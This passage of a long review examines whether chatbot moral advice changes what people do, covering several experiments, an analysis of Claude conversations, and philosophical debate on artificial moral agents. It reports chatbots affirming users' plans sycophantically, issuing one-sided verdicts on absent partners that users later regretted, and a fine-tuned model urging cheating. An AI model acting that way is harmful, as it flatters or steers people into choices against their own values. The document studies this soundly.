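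How long a change in judgement has to last to make a difference depends on the decision. A general view about honesty and loyalty could shape someone's choices for years, so it matters a lot whether a shift fades within two months. When the advice is about a single decision, its effect only has to last until the person decides and acts. If the woman asks a chatbot on Monday and tells her parents about the debts on Wednesday, they will still know when her opinion drifts back.

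## Whether people act on the advice

In the largest trial of personal advice from a chatbot, three quarters of people later reported following the advice. Three fifths of a comparison group who had only chatted about their hobbies also reported following the chatbot's advice. Experiments that measured what people did with real money had mixed results. Advice that encouraged cheating led to more cheating, but an ordinary conversation with a chatbot had no clear effect on how much people gave to charity.

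### A trial with a follow-up

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its 2,302 participants broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups.

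In eight of the groups, people spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with GPT-4o. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the chatbot had extra safety instructions, whether it was told to give specific steps or general advice, and whether it could see the person's questionnaire answers. The ninth group talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

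In the eight advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The hobby group had advice to follow because the chatbot offered about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange even in conversations about hobbies. Someone who mentions baking might get a recipe for rye bread and try it.

The 16-point gap between the groups is more informative than the 75.6%. Some people in the advice groups will have done what they already planned to do. Others will have followed a suggestion that took no effort, or said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to. People in the hobby group had the same reasons to say yes, and most did. Comparing the groups removes any effect these reasons had equally on both, and the remaining difference is probably between 10 and 22 points.

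Even so, the advice did not necessarily cause 16% of people to act. The chatbot gave advice more often in conversations about personal problems, and a person who hears more suggestions has more chances to follow one. Suppose people have a 25% chance of following any single suggestion. With three suggestions, 58% will follow at least one (1 − 0.75³), and with five, 76% will (1 − 0.75⁵). A gap of this size could therefore appear even if people were no more likely to follow a piece of personal advice than a recipe.

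The trial also had no group that thought about a personal problem without getting advice. Some of the people who phoned an estranged friend after talking to GPT-4o would have phoned anyway.

### Personal details, stakes and well-being

Access to the questionnaire answers raised reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. The true effect could be from almost nothing to about 8 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger for commercial chatbots that remember months of conversations. This is plausible, but their trial didn't test it.

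People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. A model rated the stakes by how consequential the main suggestion was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. People were slightly less likely to follow advice with higher stakes, but the difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% still followed advice with high or very high stakes. The seriousness of the problem made more difference. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems, and 62% followed it when they had described the problem as very severe.

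Luettgau and colleagues reasonably worry that users don't become more careful when more is at risk, but the result doesn't show that people were careless. Advice on a serious problem may be cautious, such as to see a doctor, and following it would then be sensible. Most participants also raised fairly low-stakes issues, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as leaving a marriage. A second model screened every reply and replaced the roughly one in a thousand that looked harmful.

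The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow suggestions and feel better for other reasons.

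### How much of this applies to moral advice

The trial did not record which conversations were moral. The closest topic is relationships, which could include moral questions, such as whether to forgive a brother, as well as practical ones, such as how to meet people in a new town. In a breakdown by what people actually discussed, 70.5% of those who talked about relationships followed the advice, compared with 73.0% for health and 64.8% for careers.

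Much health and career advice helps people do what they already want to do, such as sleep better or find a new job. Moral advice more often involves giving something up for someone else. A woman advised to tell her parents about her brother's debts may lose his trust if she does, which gives her a reason not to follow the advice. The 75.6% figure is therefore probably too high for moral advice that requires a sacrifice, though it may be about right for advice that permits users to do what they already wanted.

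The more surprising people found the advice, the more likely they were to report following it, which suggests that they weren't only following advice they had already thought of. But the researchers did not control how surprising the advice was, and people may remember an unexpected suggestion better when asked about it three weeks later.

Well-being is also a poor test of moral advice. The woman could do the right thing and feel worse for months.

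### Five days of relationship advice

A single conversation can't show whether people become more willing to follow a chatbot's advice as they get used to it. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions for one group, had a profile drawn from a long survey for another, and had no personal information for a third.

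After each session, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today" from 1 to 7. This measures intention, as did the ratings of willingness to apologise in the sycophancy experiments, and the researchers did not check whether participants followed the advice. Intentions are still informative, since people in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues who intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report later that they had.

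After the first session, agreement was 0.34 points lower in the memory group and 0.39 points lower in the survey group than in the group without personalisation. The chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so having too much information about users can't explain the memory group's result. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions on how to personalise replies may have changed the way it spoke. Agreement then rose in every group, by about 0.08 points per session without personalisation and 0.13 with the survey profile, so the gap between those two groups had shrunk by about half by the fifth day.

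The two studies' results on personalisation seem to conflict, since it slightly increased reported action in one and at first reduced intentions in the other. Both effects are modest, and the chatbots used personal details in different ways. Neither study supports the idea that access to personal details alone makes a chatbot far more influential.

The rise over five days is some evidence that familiarity makes people more receptive, but the topics changed too. On the first listed topic, people drew up a "blueprint" for a future relationship, which gave them little to act on, while the third was about setting boundaries with a particular person. If everyone took the topics in that order, the advice may have become more practical, which could also explain the rise.

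### Advice to cheat

Both studies relied on what people said about themselves. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) measured conduct by having 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result. Participants earned 50p for a one and up to £3 for a six, in steps of 50p, although the researchers paid only a randomly chosen tenth of them. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports would average 3.5, so a higher average in a large group reveals dishonesty.

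Some participants first read a short text that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Other people wrote half the texts, and GPT-J, an early open language model, wrote the rest after training on examples of such advice. The table gives the results for participants who knew only that the author was equally likely to be a person or an AI.

| Advice | Average report |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| Encouraging honesty, by AI | 4.00 |
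| Encouraging honesty, by a person | 3.92 |
| Encouraging dishonesty, by AI | 4.59 |
| Encouraging dishonesty, by a person | 4.58 |

AI advice to cheat raised the average reported die roll by 0.61, an effect size of about 0.4. The share of people who reported a six rose from 21% to 32%, compared with about 17% expected from honest reporting. Telling participants that an AI had written the advice made no difference (the average was 4.61), which fits the earlier finding that disclosure offers little protection.

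Advice to be honest had no detectable effect. People who read no advice over-reported by about half a point, so there was cheating to reduce. The confidence interval includes a fall of up to about 0.28 points, so the AI's advice could have removed anywhere from none to a little over half of the cheating.

People may follow advice to cheat more readily than advice to be honest because it gives them an excuse to take money they already want. Those who had read advice to cheat rated over-reporting as more justifiable (41 out of 100) than those who had read advice to be honest (28). Self-interested advice may have worked similarly in the experiment about selling a laptop to an uncle.

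Leib and colleagues provide good evidence that AI-written advice can change what people do, at least when a small lie earns up to £2.50, but they do not show that ordinary chatbots make people dishonest. The model they used, GPT-J, had learned from texts by people who stood to earn a bonus if readers followed their advice, so somebody had chosen the advice's conclusion in advance. A current chatbot might well refuse to recommend lying for money.

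Having an excuse may also affect how other people react. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made selfish or generous choices after reading advice from GPT-4, advice from a person, or no advice, and others then decided whether to punish them. According to a summary in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the source of the advice affected how responsible the decision-makers seemed, but not how much others would pay to punish selfishness.

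### A live conversation about giving

Maier and colleagues' own experiment is closer to everyday use because the chatbot had no instructions to push people in either direction. About 420 people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. Beforehand, each discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, with another participant, or with nobody.

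People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the chatbot may still have had an effect. The published figures imply that it could have led people to give anything from about £10 less than they would with no advice, a drop of a third, to about £1 more.

Participants still rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, with effect sizes of about 0.9 to 1. In other studies, people trusted human moral advisors more than AI. The results may differ because the human advisors here were strangers from the same pool of participants, they wrote about 65 words per conversation compared with the chatbot's 525, and more than a third of the people who talked to them doubted that they were human.

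The chatbot's agreeableness may explain why it had so little effect. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisors suggested. A model's answer in a test can therefore be a poor guide to what it advises someone who has already mentioned a preference.

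The design may have made people harder to influence, because those in the advice groups stated an amount before the conversation and may have wanted to stick to it. Individual changes in opposite directions could also have left the average unchanged. A few people changed their amount by more than £50, although this happened with human advisors too.

The source of the advice may also matter. Maier and colleagues cite experiments by Babin and Chauhan in which human advice led to more generous behaviour in economic games than AI advice did. Together, these experiments show that advice with a fixed aim can change behaviour, but not how often ordinary advice does.

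### When users hand over the judgement

In experiments, researchers arrange for people to get advice. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, instead examines how far Claude's users let it decide for them, using 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model filtered out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for three kinds of risk.

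"Value judgment distortion potential" is the kind closest to moral advice. It arises when users delegate moral judgements, or the understanding of their own values, to the chatbot, whose values could then override theirs. In a mild case, a user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion but makes the final decision. In a moderate case, the user treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong, for example by writing "tell me if I'm a good person." In a severe case, the user systematically hands over moral judgement, with remarks like "I only trust your ethical guidance."

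The other two kinds concern beliefs and actions. Reality distortion potential is the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, and action distortion potential arises when users leave value-laden decisions or actions largely to the chatbot. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
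| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About one Claude conversation in 190 had moderate or severe potential for value judgment distortion. If the same rates held on a service with 100 million conversations a day, more than 500,000 conversations daily would have that potential, including about 48,000 where it was severe.

The risk was much more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds, compared with roughly 5% for society and culture, 5% for health and wellness, and under 1% for software. The rates for value judgments alone can't be higher than these. Anthropic's summary gives somewhat higher figures, including 9.5% for relationships, which also rank first there.

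All these rates depend on Claude's ratings. In a check, more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A program that labelled every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. The rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

### Verdicts on other people and messages to send

When users left moral judgements to Claude, it most often judged someone's character, usually that of a person in the user's life. In long conversations about romantic relationships, it called partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive". It also told users "you must leave" or "block them". In some disputes it divided the blame by percentage.

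Users nearly always asked for these verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong" or "did I handle it correctly", and they rarely argued with the answers. Some conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges, but they didn't usually become more extreme. Users tended to return for another verdict on the same situation.

Claude also wrote messages for users to send. In one group of conversations about romance, it supplied the exact wording, the emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". Users pasted in each reply they received and asked what to say next. If the woman with the indebted brother did the same, she would send him an apology written by the chatbot and then ask it how to answer his reply.

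The study describes about 50 cases in which people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. They often came back to express regret, writing "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". These cases are among the few direct signs in chat logs that someone acted on advice and wished they hadn't.

Conversations rarely contained signs that a distortion had occurred, which the researchers call "actualized" distortion. They found actualized action distortion in 0.018% of all conversations, or about 270. That is roughly 2% of the number with moderate or severe potential for it. They found no actualized value judgment distortion in the sample.

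### Higher ratings and a rising trend

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that those with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Training chatbots on such ratings could reward them for taking over people's decisions. But in a test on 360 invented prompts, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did little to encourage or discourage this behaviour.

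Users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs that they had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. Anthropic presents this as a gap between how such conversations feel at the time and how people see them afterwards. That may be right, but the comparison is partly circular. The researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of these cases, and someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs up. People who had adopted false beliefs, and mostly showed no regret, still gave above-average ratings.

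In the same rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the rise, because the share also grew within the riskiest topics. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest increase, but the rise took several months, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. Users may also have become more comfortable confiding in Claude.

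People may also have changed which conversations they rate. If better models give users fewer failed tasks to complain about, conversations in which people hand over decisions make up a larger share of the ratings, even if they are no more common. The researchers can't tell how much each cause contributed, so the trend is weak evidence that people are becoming more dependent.

### Why potential is not harm

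The study compares a chatbot's position to a doctor's. Patients depend on doctors to treat their illness and to help them understand it, so doctors could easily mislead them, but most patients are better off seeing one. Likewise, a user who lets Claude decide a moral question may get an answer that fits their values, and a partner Claude calls abusive may in fact be abusive.

The ratings also don't measure whether the advice was good. The researchers assume people must discover their values for themselves, so a chatbot that persuaded someone to give up a cruel grudge could still count as a risk if the person simply took its word. Readers who care more about outcomes than authenticity may not consider that harmful.

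Few users express regret in the logs, but this doesn't mean that harm is rare. The researchers saw each conversation separately, and a user who regrets a message has little reason to return to the same chat and say so. Some people may never realise that they have adopted a judgement they would have rejected after more thought.

Suppose the woman writes "just tell me what to do about my brother", and then tells her parents because Claude says she should. The transcript could be the same whether or not this choice fits her own values. She would have made it herself after a week's thought if honesty with her parents matters more to her than the promise, but it goes against her values if loyalty to her brother matters more.

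## Whether wide use settles if artificial moral agents should be built

While philosophers debated whether anyone should build artificial moral agents, companies released chatbots that hundreds of millions of people now use, some of them for advice about their lives. It is tempting to conclude that events have overtaken the debate. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. Chatbots in wide use give moral advice that changes what people judge.
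2. A system that does this is an artificial moral agent in the sense the debate was about.
3. Once such agents are in wide use, the question whether to build them has been answered.

Several authors hold something close to one of these premises, but none defends the whole argument. The first premise is the best supported. Landes, Francis and Everett found that a chatbot's advice can shift moral judgements, as did the teams behind the trolley experiments. However, the experimenters usually chose the direction of the advice, and ordinary replies may have less effect.

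Snoswell and colleagues come close to the second premise when they write that language models increasingly serve as artificial moral advisors. In a 2025 article, fellows of FASPE, a professional ethics programme, call the models "a new kind of moral actor" because their interactions with people are so personal.

Neither Ben Byford nor Brophy concludes that the debate over artificial moral agents is over because AI is already in use. Byford, who runs a podcast on machine ethics, wrote that "the ship has already sailed" on keeping AI out of ethical decisions, and he wanted research on moral machines to continue. He was one of eight contributors to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. Brophy's *Black Box Deployed* (2025) likewise remarks that the deployment of advanced AI is "already underway",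 and Brophy wants better ways to judge moral machines.

### An advice column also influences people

According to Scientific American, the London newspaper the Athenian Mercury may have printed the first advice column in 1691. Advice columns have presumably changed many readers' minds since then, but people don't regard newspapers as moral agents, because the columnists form the judgements. If influence were enough to make something a moral agent, novels and sermons would be moral agents too.

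A chatbot differs from a newspaper in that no human has considered the case before it answers. When a woman asks whether to tell her parents about her brother's debts, nobody at the company has heard of him, and the model has to work out a reply from what she typed. If that makes the model a moral agent, it does so because of how the model arrives at its advice, regardless of whether she follows it.

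In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan use the philosopher James Moor's scale to distinguish machines that merely affect people from machines that make moral judgements.

| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Has effects that matter ethically | A kettle that can burn your hand |
| Implicit ethical agent | Behaves acceptably because its designers made it safe | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
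| Explicit ethical agent | Represents ethical considerations and applies them to new situations | A car that swerves towards the fewest people because it calculates that this maximises happiness |
| Full ethical agent | Does the same, and also has consciousness, intentions and free will | An adult human |

Formosa and Ryan reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for the last two levels. A chatbot that only influences people is at the first level, which also includes kettles. They say a neural network trained on ethical data could reach the third level if it can adjust to new situations, and they count advisors and conversation bots as candidates.

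But they also say that Corti, the program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, is not a moral agent because it "merely advises humans". A chatbot merely advises humans too. Yet they treat MedEthEx, the early program that advised doctors on ethical dilemmas, as a potential moral agent, so giving advice can't be what disqualifies Corti. The more likely difference is that Corti estimates a medical risk, while MedEthEx recommends what a doctor ought to do. By that test, a chatbot resembles Corti when it explains what a guarantor owes, and MedEthEx when it tells a sister to break her promise.

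The definition that van Wynsberghe and Robbins use raises a similar problem. It covers only robots that reason morally without a user's real-time input, so it seems to exclude chatbots, which do nothing until a user types. But one of their own examples, a robot that has to decide whether to fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine, is also responding to a request. They presumably meant that the user doesn't supply the moral reasoning, which is also true when someone asks a chatbot what to do.

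The philosopher Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the joint reply, offers a more direct test. If a task requires moral agency when a human does it, then an autonomous machine that takes over the task also takes on a moral role. Telling a friend to break a promise requires moral judgement, so by Fossa's test a chatbot that does this takes on a moral role. Fossa also warns that words such as "agency" and "morality" change meaning when people apply them to machines.

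### Acting like a moral agent and being one

Semler (2025), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, finds that writers use "artificial moral agent" in three ways. "Separatist" writers mean a machine that works in morally sensitive settings or behaves as if it were a moral agent, without claiming that it is one. "Revisionist" writers change the definition of moral agency so that machines can meet it. "Accommodating" writers keep the traditional concept and ask whether any machine satisfies it. The second premise is easy to defend in the separatist sense but much harder to defend in the accommodating one.

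Semler mostly takes the accommodating approach. The long abstract of the thesis opens with an example in which Tommy destroys Marvin's house. If Tommy is a gust of wind or a giraffe, Tommy has done nothing morally wrong. If Tommy is a human, we can ask whether the act was wrong and whether Tommy is responsible for it. Semler thinks these questions can have different answers, and separates agents whose acts can be wrong from agents we can also hold responsible.

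On this account, a machine could be a moral agent without being conscious, but the systems Semler examined, including large language models, did not qualify. They had no mental states and so could not act intentionally. They also lacked moral understanding and did not respond to moral reasons.

The first of these claims depends on what a mental state is, so better test results alone won't overturn it. The second is partly empirical, and the thesis dates from January 2025. Recent models are much better at picking out what matters in a written case. But some change their verdict when the options "yes" and "no" swap places, which is odd for something that responds to moral reasons. Humans are inconsistent too, and they still count as moral agents.

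Brophy assumes that language models have no agency and asks whether they still behave enough like a moral person to be useful. Brophy proposes ten criteria: moral concordance, context sensitivity, normative integrity, metaethical awareness, systemic resilience, trustworthiness, corrigibility, partial transparency, functional autonomy and moral imagination.

Moral concordance requires a chatbot to give only replies that reasonable people could defend, so it could give two sisters opposite advice and still meet this requirement. Metaethical awareness means recognising when people reasonably disagree. Normative integrity means keeping to the same values across situations, which a chatbot fails to do if it sides with whichever sister is telling the story.

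Brophy also accepts what the paper calls "sound confabulation", a justification that supports the verdict even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it. The woman can still use such a justification. If the chatbot points out that her parents can't see the risk, she can weigh that reason wherever it came from. But the justification is less useful to anyone trying to predict the chatbot's advice to the next user, because a reason that played no part in one verdict doesn't help much in predicting another.

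One objection is that this is "moral fakery". Brophy replies that an actor who reliably does what a virtuous person would do is good enough for practical purposes, and that humans, too, often make up their reasons afterwards. *Moral zombies*, which defends the view that algorithms are not moral agents, doubts that anyone will build a machine that behaves like a moral person in every respect. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (2026) objects from the standpoint of virtue ethics, the tradition that judges conduct by character. On this view, a virtuous person does the right thing for the right reasons, and two agents can behave identically even if only one has those reasons.

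*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors, makes part of this dispute testable. It distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Readers who rate a chatbot's advice as highly as a columnist's are judging its performance. The advice may be good only because it resembles published replies to similar letters, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

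A researcher could test a model's competence by changing one fact in the sister's story. If her brother has already told their parents, the promise is no longer an obstacle, and a competent model should drop its advice about breaking it. If he owes the money to a different bank, the advice should stay the same. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, the paper argues that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. A model that has only learned to imitate good answers may fail when a case is unlike anything in its training data.

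Researchers don't all use the word "competence" this way. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as "the ability to act in accordance with moral principles". A machine could arguably have that ability without responding to the reasons behind the principles. A headline that calls a model "morally competent" could therefore mean only that it acts in line with moral principles, or that it also responds to the reasons behind them.

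The second premise is therefore true only if "artificial moral agent" means roughly a machine that works out and delivers moral verdicts. Many machine ethicists did use the term in about that sense. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* describes a growing trend to separate moral agency from responsibility, and *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* quotes one philosopher's definition of a moral agent as anything that "does the right thing morally, however determined". Under such a weak definition, though, the argument would show at most that people no longer need to debate whether to build machines that deliver verdicts. It would leave open whether to build machines that understand moral reasons and act on them by themselves.

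### Who stands behind the advice

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that a machine can't even be a moral advisor in the way a person can. In one thought experiment, Adam has to decide whether doctors should keep treating his father, who is in a coma. With treatment, his father will most likely live another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam enters the details into an app that very accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, then follows its suggestion and sleeps soundly.

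Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam's behaviour shallow, but there seems to be nothing shallow about Brian, who uses an app to calculate compound interest on a mortgage, or Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about his engine. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to explain the difference. A sum has the same answer whoever works it out, so Brian can leave it to someone else, and if the app is wrong he can say that he relied on a good source. Adam's decision is his own. If he comes to regret it, he will feel remorse for what he did to his father, and having used a good app won't console him.

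Sparrow agrees that people should often ask for moral advice, but thinks its weight depends on who gives it. Someone who has made the same decision about a parent can give Adam meaningful advice, even in words that would be banal on a tea towel. They can "stand behind" those words because they know how serious the matter is and others can hold them responsible for what they say. A machine has no life that could show it understands what Adam stands to lose, and no face or voice by which he could tell real concern from an imitation. Sparrow concludes that it can at most advise him as a book can, for example by explaining a moral theory.

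Experiments on persuasion can't refute Sparrow's claim, which is about how much weight advice deserves, not how much people give it. If Sparrow is right, the experiments are more worrying, because they show people being influenced by an advisor with no moral authority.

The emphasis on faces and bodies is harder to accept, because people who read an advice column or strangers' replies on Reddit can't see the writer and may know nothing about the writer's life. A columnist can still apologise for bad advice and feel ashamed of it, which may be enough to preserve the difference between human and chatbot advice. Comparing chatbots to books is also a larger concession than it seems, because books have changed many people's moral views, and a chatbot, unlike a book, can ask the woman what her brother said when he made her promise.

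In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) extend the argument to everything machines "say". Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they hold that to assert something is to take responsibility for it. A parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things asserts nothing, because it can't answer for a mistake. Likewise, a machine's output gives people a reason to believe or do something only if a human vouches for it.

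An engineer can vouch for a mortgage calculator after checking its results, but it is much less clear who could vouch for a chatbot's advice about a brother's debts. The developer hasn't seen the question, and there is no agreed list of answers to check the chatbot against. A company might be able to vouch for a narrower claim, such as that its chatbot almost never encourages people to cheat.

If Sparrow is right, the second premise is false however many people use chatbots, so the argument from wide use fails. But it would also mean that many people are getting moral advice from something that can't take responsibility for it.

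### Whether moral machines were inevitable

The third premise resembles the claim by machine ethicists Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach that artificial moral agents are "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins rejected that claim. They agreed that robots would enter hospitals and war zones, but distinguished being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt someone, so its trainers make sure it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

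They argued that if a machine in a hospital has a moral role, somebody gave it that role, and the example of Corti shows that people can choose not to. If it has no moral role, it doesn't need moral reasoning any more than the hospital's coffee machine does. Either way, they saw no evidence that moral machines were inevitable.

Formosa and Ryan accept that inevitability is not a reason in favour of anything. They think it could show at most that opposing artificial moral agents is pointless. They defend these machines on other grounds, arguing that safety features are not always enough. A robot might have to rescue someone, choose which of two people to protect, or respect a patient's refusal to take medicine even though taking it would be safer. A self-driving car about to crash has no time to ask a human. They conclude that some machines should make moral judgements and others, such as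 toasters, should not.

The contributors to the joint reply were also cautious about calling artificial moral agents inevitable. Susan and Michael Anderson, who created MedEthEx, thought only that autonomous machines would inevitably do things that matter ethically, and that someone would therefore have to study machine ethics. They wanted humans to stay involved in decisions where people disagree about what is right. Alan Winfield, who models simple ethical behaviour in robots, doubted it was wise to use such robots outside the laboratory.

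Most of these examples concern machines with a particular job, such as driving or nursing. A general-purpose chatbot has no such job, and users often give it its moral role. Formosa and Ryan's reasons for building moral machines hardly apply to the woman with the indebted brother, who has time to think and nobody to rescue from immediate danger. The case for letting a chatbot advise her needs another basis, perhaps that it is useful and she has promised not to ask her family.

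The proposals of van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't fit chatbots well either. They would restrict where an unpredictable machine can operate, as AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, is restricted to a board game. But chatbots answer questions on any subject, so people will ask them moral ones. The proposed moratorium would apply to robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", and a company can sell a general assistant without making that claim.

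The wide use of chatbots for moral advice doesn't prove that artificial moral agents were inevitable. Companies released these chatbots, but they could have trained them differently or released them more slowly.

### Existing, being right and continuing

"The question has been answered" could mean that artificial moral agents exist, that it was right to build them, or that companies should keep providing them. Usage figures can show only that they exist. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make a similar point about public trust. People accept that phone apps track their location, but that doesn't make the tracking acceptable. Leaded petrol was once standard in much of the world, but governments banned it when the harm became clear.

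Whether it was right to build chatbots depends on what developers knew at the time and what else they could have done. OpenAI released ChatGPT before anyone had tested its influence on moral judgement. Whether that was reckless affects who deserves blame but doesn't determine what anyone should do next.

Whether to continue a service depends on what would happen from now on. Keeping one that should never have been released could be right if many people now depend on it and withdrawing it would hurt them. Later research could also show that a service does harm, which could make it wrong to continue even if releasing it was reasonable.

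### Why there may be no way back

The best defence of the third premise is that having no machines with moral influence is no longer an option. One can make this defence without showing that it was right to build chatbots.

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to decline all moral questions. When the woman asks about her brother's debts, it replies that it can't advise on family matters. If she does nothing, her parents will sign the lease without knowing the risk. She might take the refusal to mean that she has no clear duty to speak, much as people in the sycophancy research often took neutral replies for approval. Even a purely factual answer could sway her, since learning that guarantors have to pay a tenant's unpaid rent would give her a reason to warn her parents.

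Refusing consistently would also be difficult. Moral questions come up in requests for help with emails, budgets and childcare, and a chatbot that avoided them all would be of little use. If Fossa is right that certain tasks involve a moral role, a company can't automate personal advice and leave out the moral part.

Companies are unlikely to withdraw chatbots altogether, since most users probably do not come for moral advice. If one company closed its service, its users could move to a competitor. A government could ban companies from offering chatbots in its territory, but people who had already downloaded an open model could keep running it.

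This is a good argument that machines will keep influencing moral judgements, but it doesn't show that all replies influence people equally. A refusal leaves the woman with the considerations she already had, while a confident verdict pushes her in one direction and may push millions of others the same way. A doctor can't avoid influencing patients either, but it still matters a great deal whether the doctor explains the options or gives orders.

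### Why the decision keeps returning

Developers keep replacing the models behind their chatbots, and a new model can give different moral advice from the last, as OpenAI's did on the trolley problem. With each release, developers therefore have to decide again whether the model is fit to advise people. They could require the kind of evidence of competence that Haas and colleagues describe before letting a model give verdicts on serious matters.

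Sparrow and Flenady argue that permission to rely on a machine is never final. They compare it to judge-made law, in which a later judge can depart from an earlier decision but must justify doing so. A society that has let people rely on chatbots for moral advice could likewise reconsider after learning more about the effects.

Developers can also restrict the role without abolishing it. Adam Poulsen, first author of the joint reply, wanted care robots to have only "limited moral freedom", making ethical decisions only in situations set out in advance. A company could apply the same idea to a chatbot by training it not to call someone's partner "toxic" based on one side's account. It could also have the chatbot ask for missing facts before taking a side, or set stricter rules for teenagers. Formosa and Ryan recommend shifting the debate from whether to build moral machines to which kinds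 are appropriate, in which settings and for what purposes.

Wide use can even be a reason to reopen the question. Some critics worry about moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills through lack of practice. Formosa and Ryan reply that a single moral machine in a laboratory would not cause deskilling, which becomes a concern only if such machines are widespread and people leave much of their moral thinking to them. Chatbots now meet the first condition, but it is less certain how much moral thinking people leave to them. The study of Claude's logs could not show whether anyone's skills had declined.

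Advising is also different from acting, so the popularity of chatbots that give advice doesn't settle whether to build systems that make moral decisions for people. Semler argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to AI even when its outputs are reliable, because what should have been somebody's moral action becomes mere behaviour. If a chatbot persuades the woman to tell her parents, she still makes the decision and can explain it to her brother. If an AI system with access to her email notices the lease and warns her parents without asking her, they get the same information, but nobody has decided to break the promise. Such a system is closer to the robots in the original debate, and Haas and colleagues expect models to make more decisions and take more actions on people's behalf.

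Overall, the third premise fails. Some moral influence from machines is now unavoidable in practice, but its extent, its form and whom it affects still depend on decisions developers and governments have yet to make.

### Verdicts or questions

Even people who consider it settled whether artificial moral agents should be built still have to decide how a chatbot should respond when someone asks what to do. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai contrast two designs. An "authority machine" collects the facts and gives advice that users are meant to take at face value. An "inspiration machine" gives users something to think about and leaves the conclusion to them.

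The purest authority machine would make all of a person's moral decisions. In the 1990s the computer scientist James Gips suggested that machines might reason better than people because they are impartial and don't get tired. The philosopher Eric Dietrich later proposed that humans should eventually make way for morally superior machines.

Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor is more modest, because it works from principles the user chooses, within limits set by moral experts. If the woman told it that loyalty matters more to her than honesty, it would probably advise her to keep her brother's secret. It would also warn her about biases that might be affecting her judgement.

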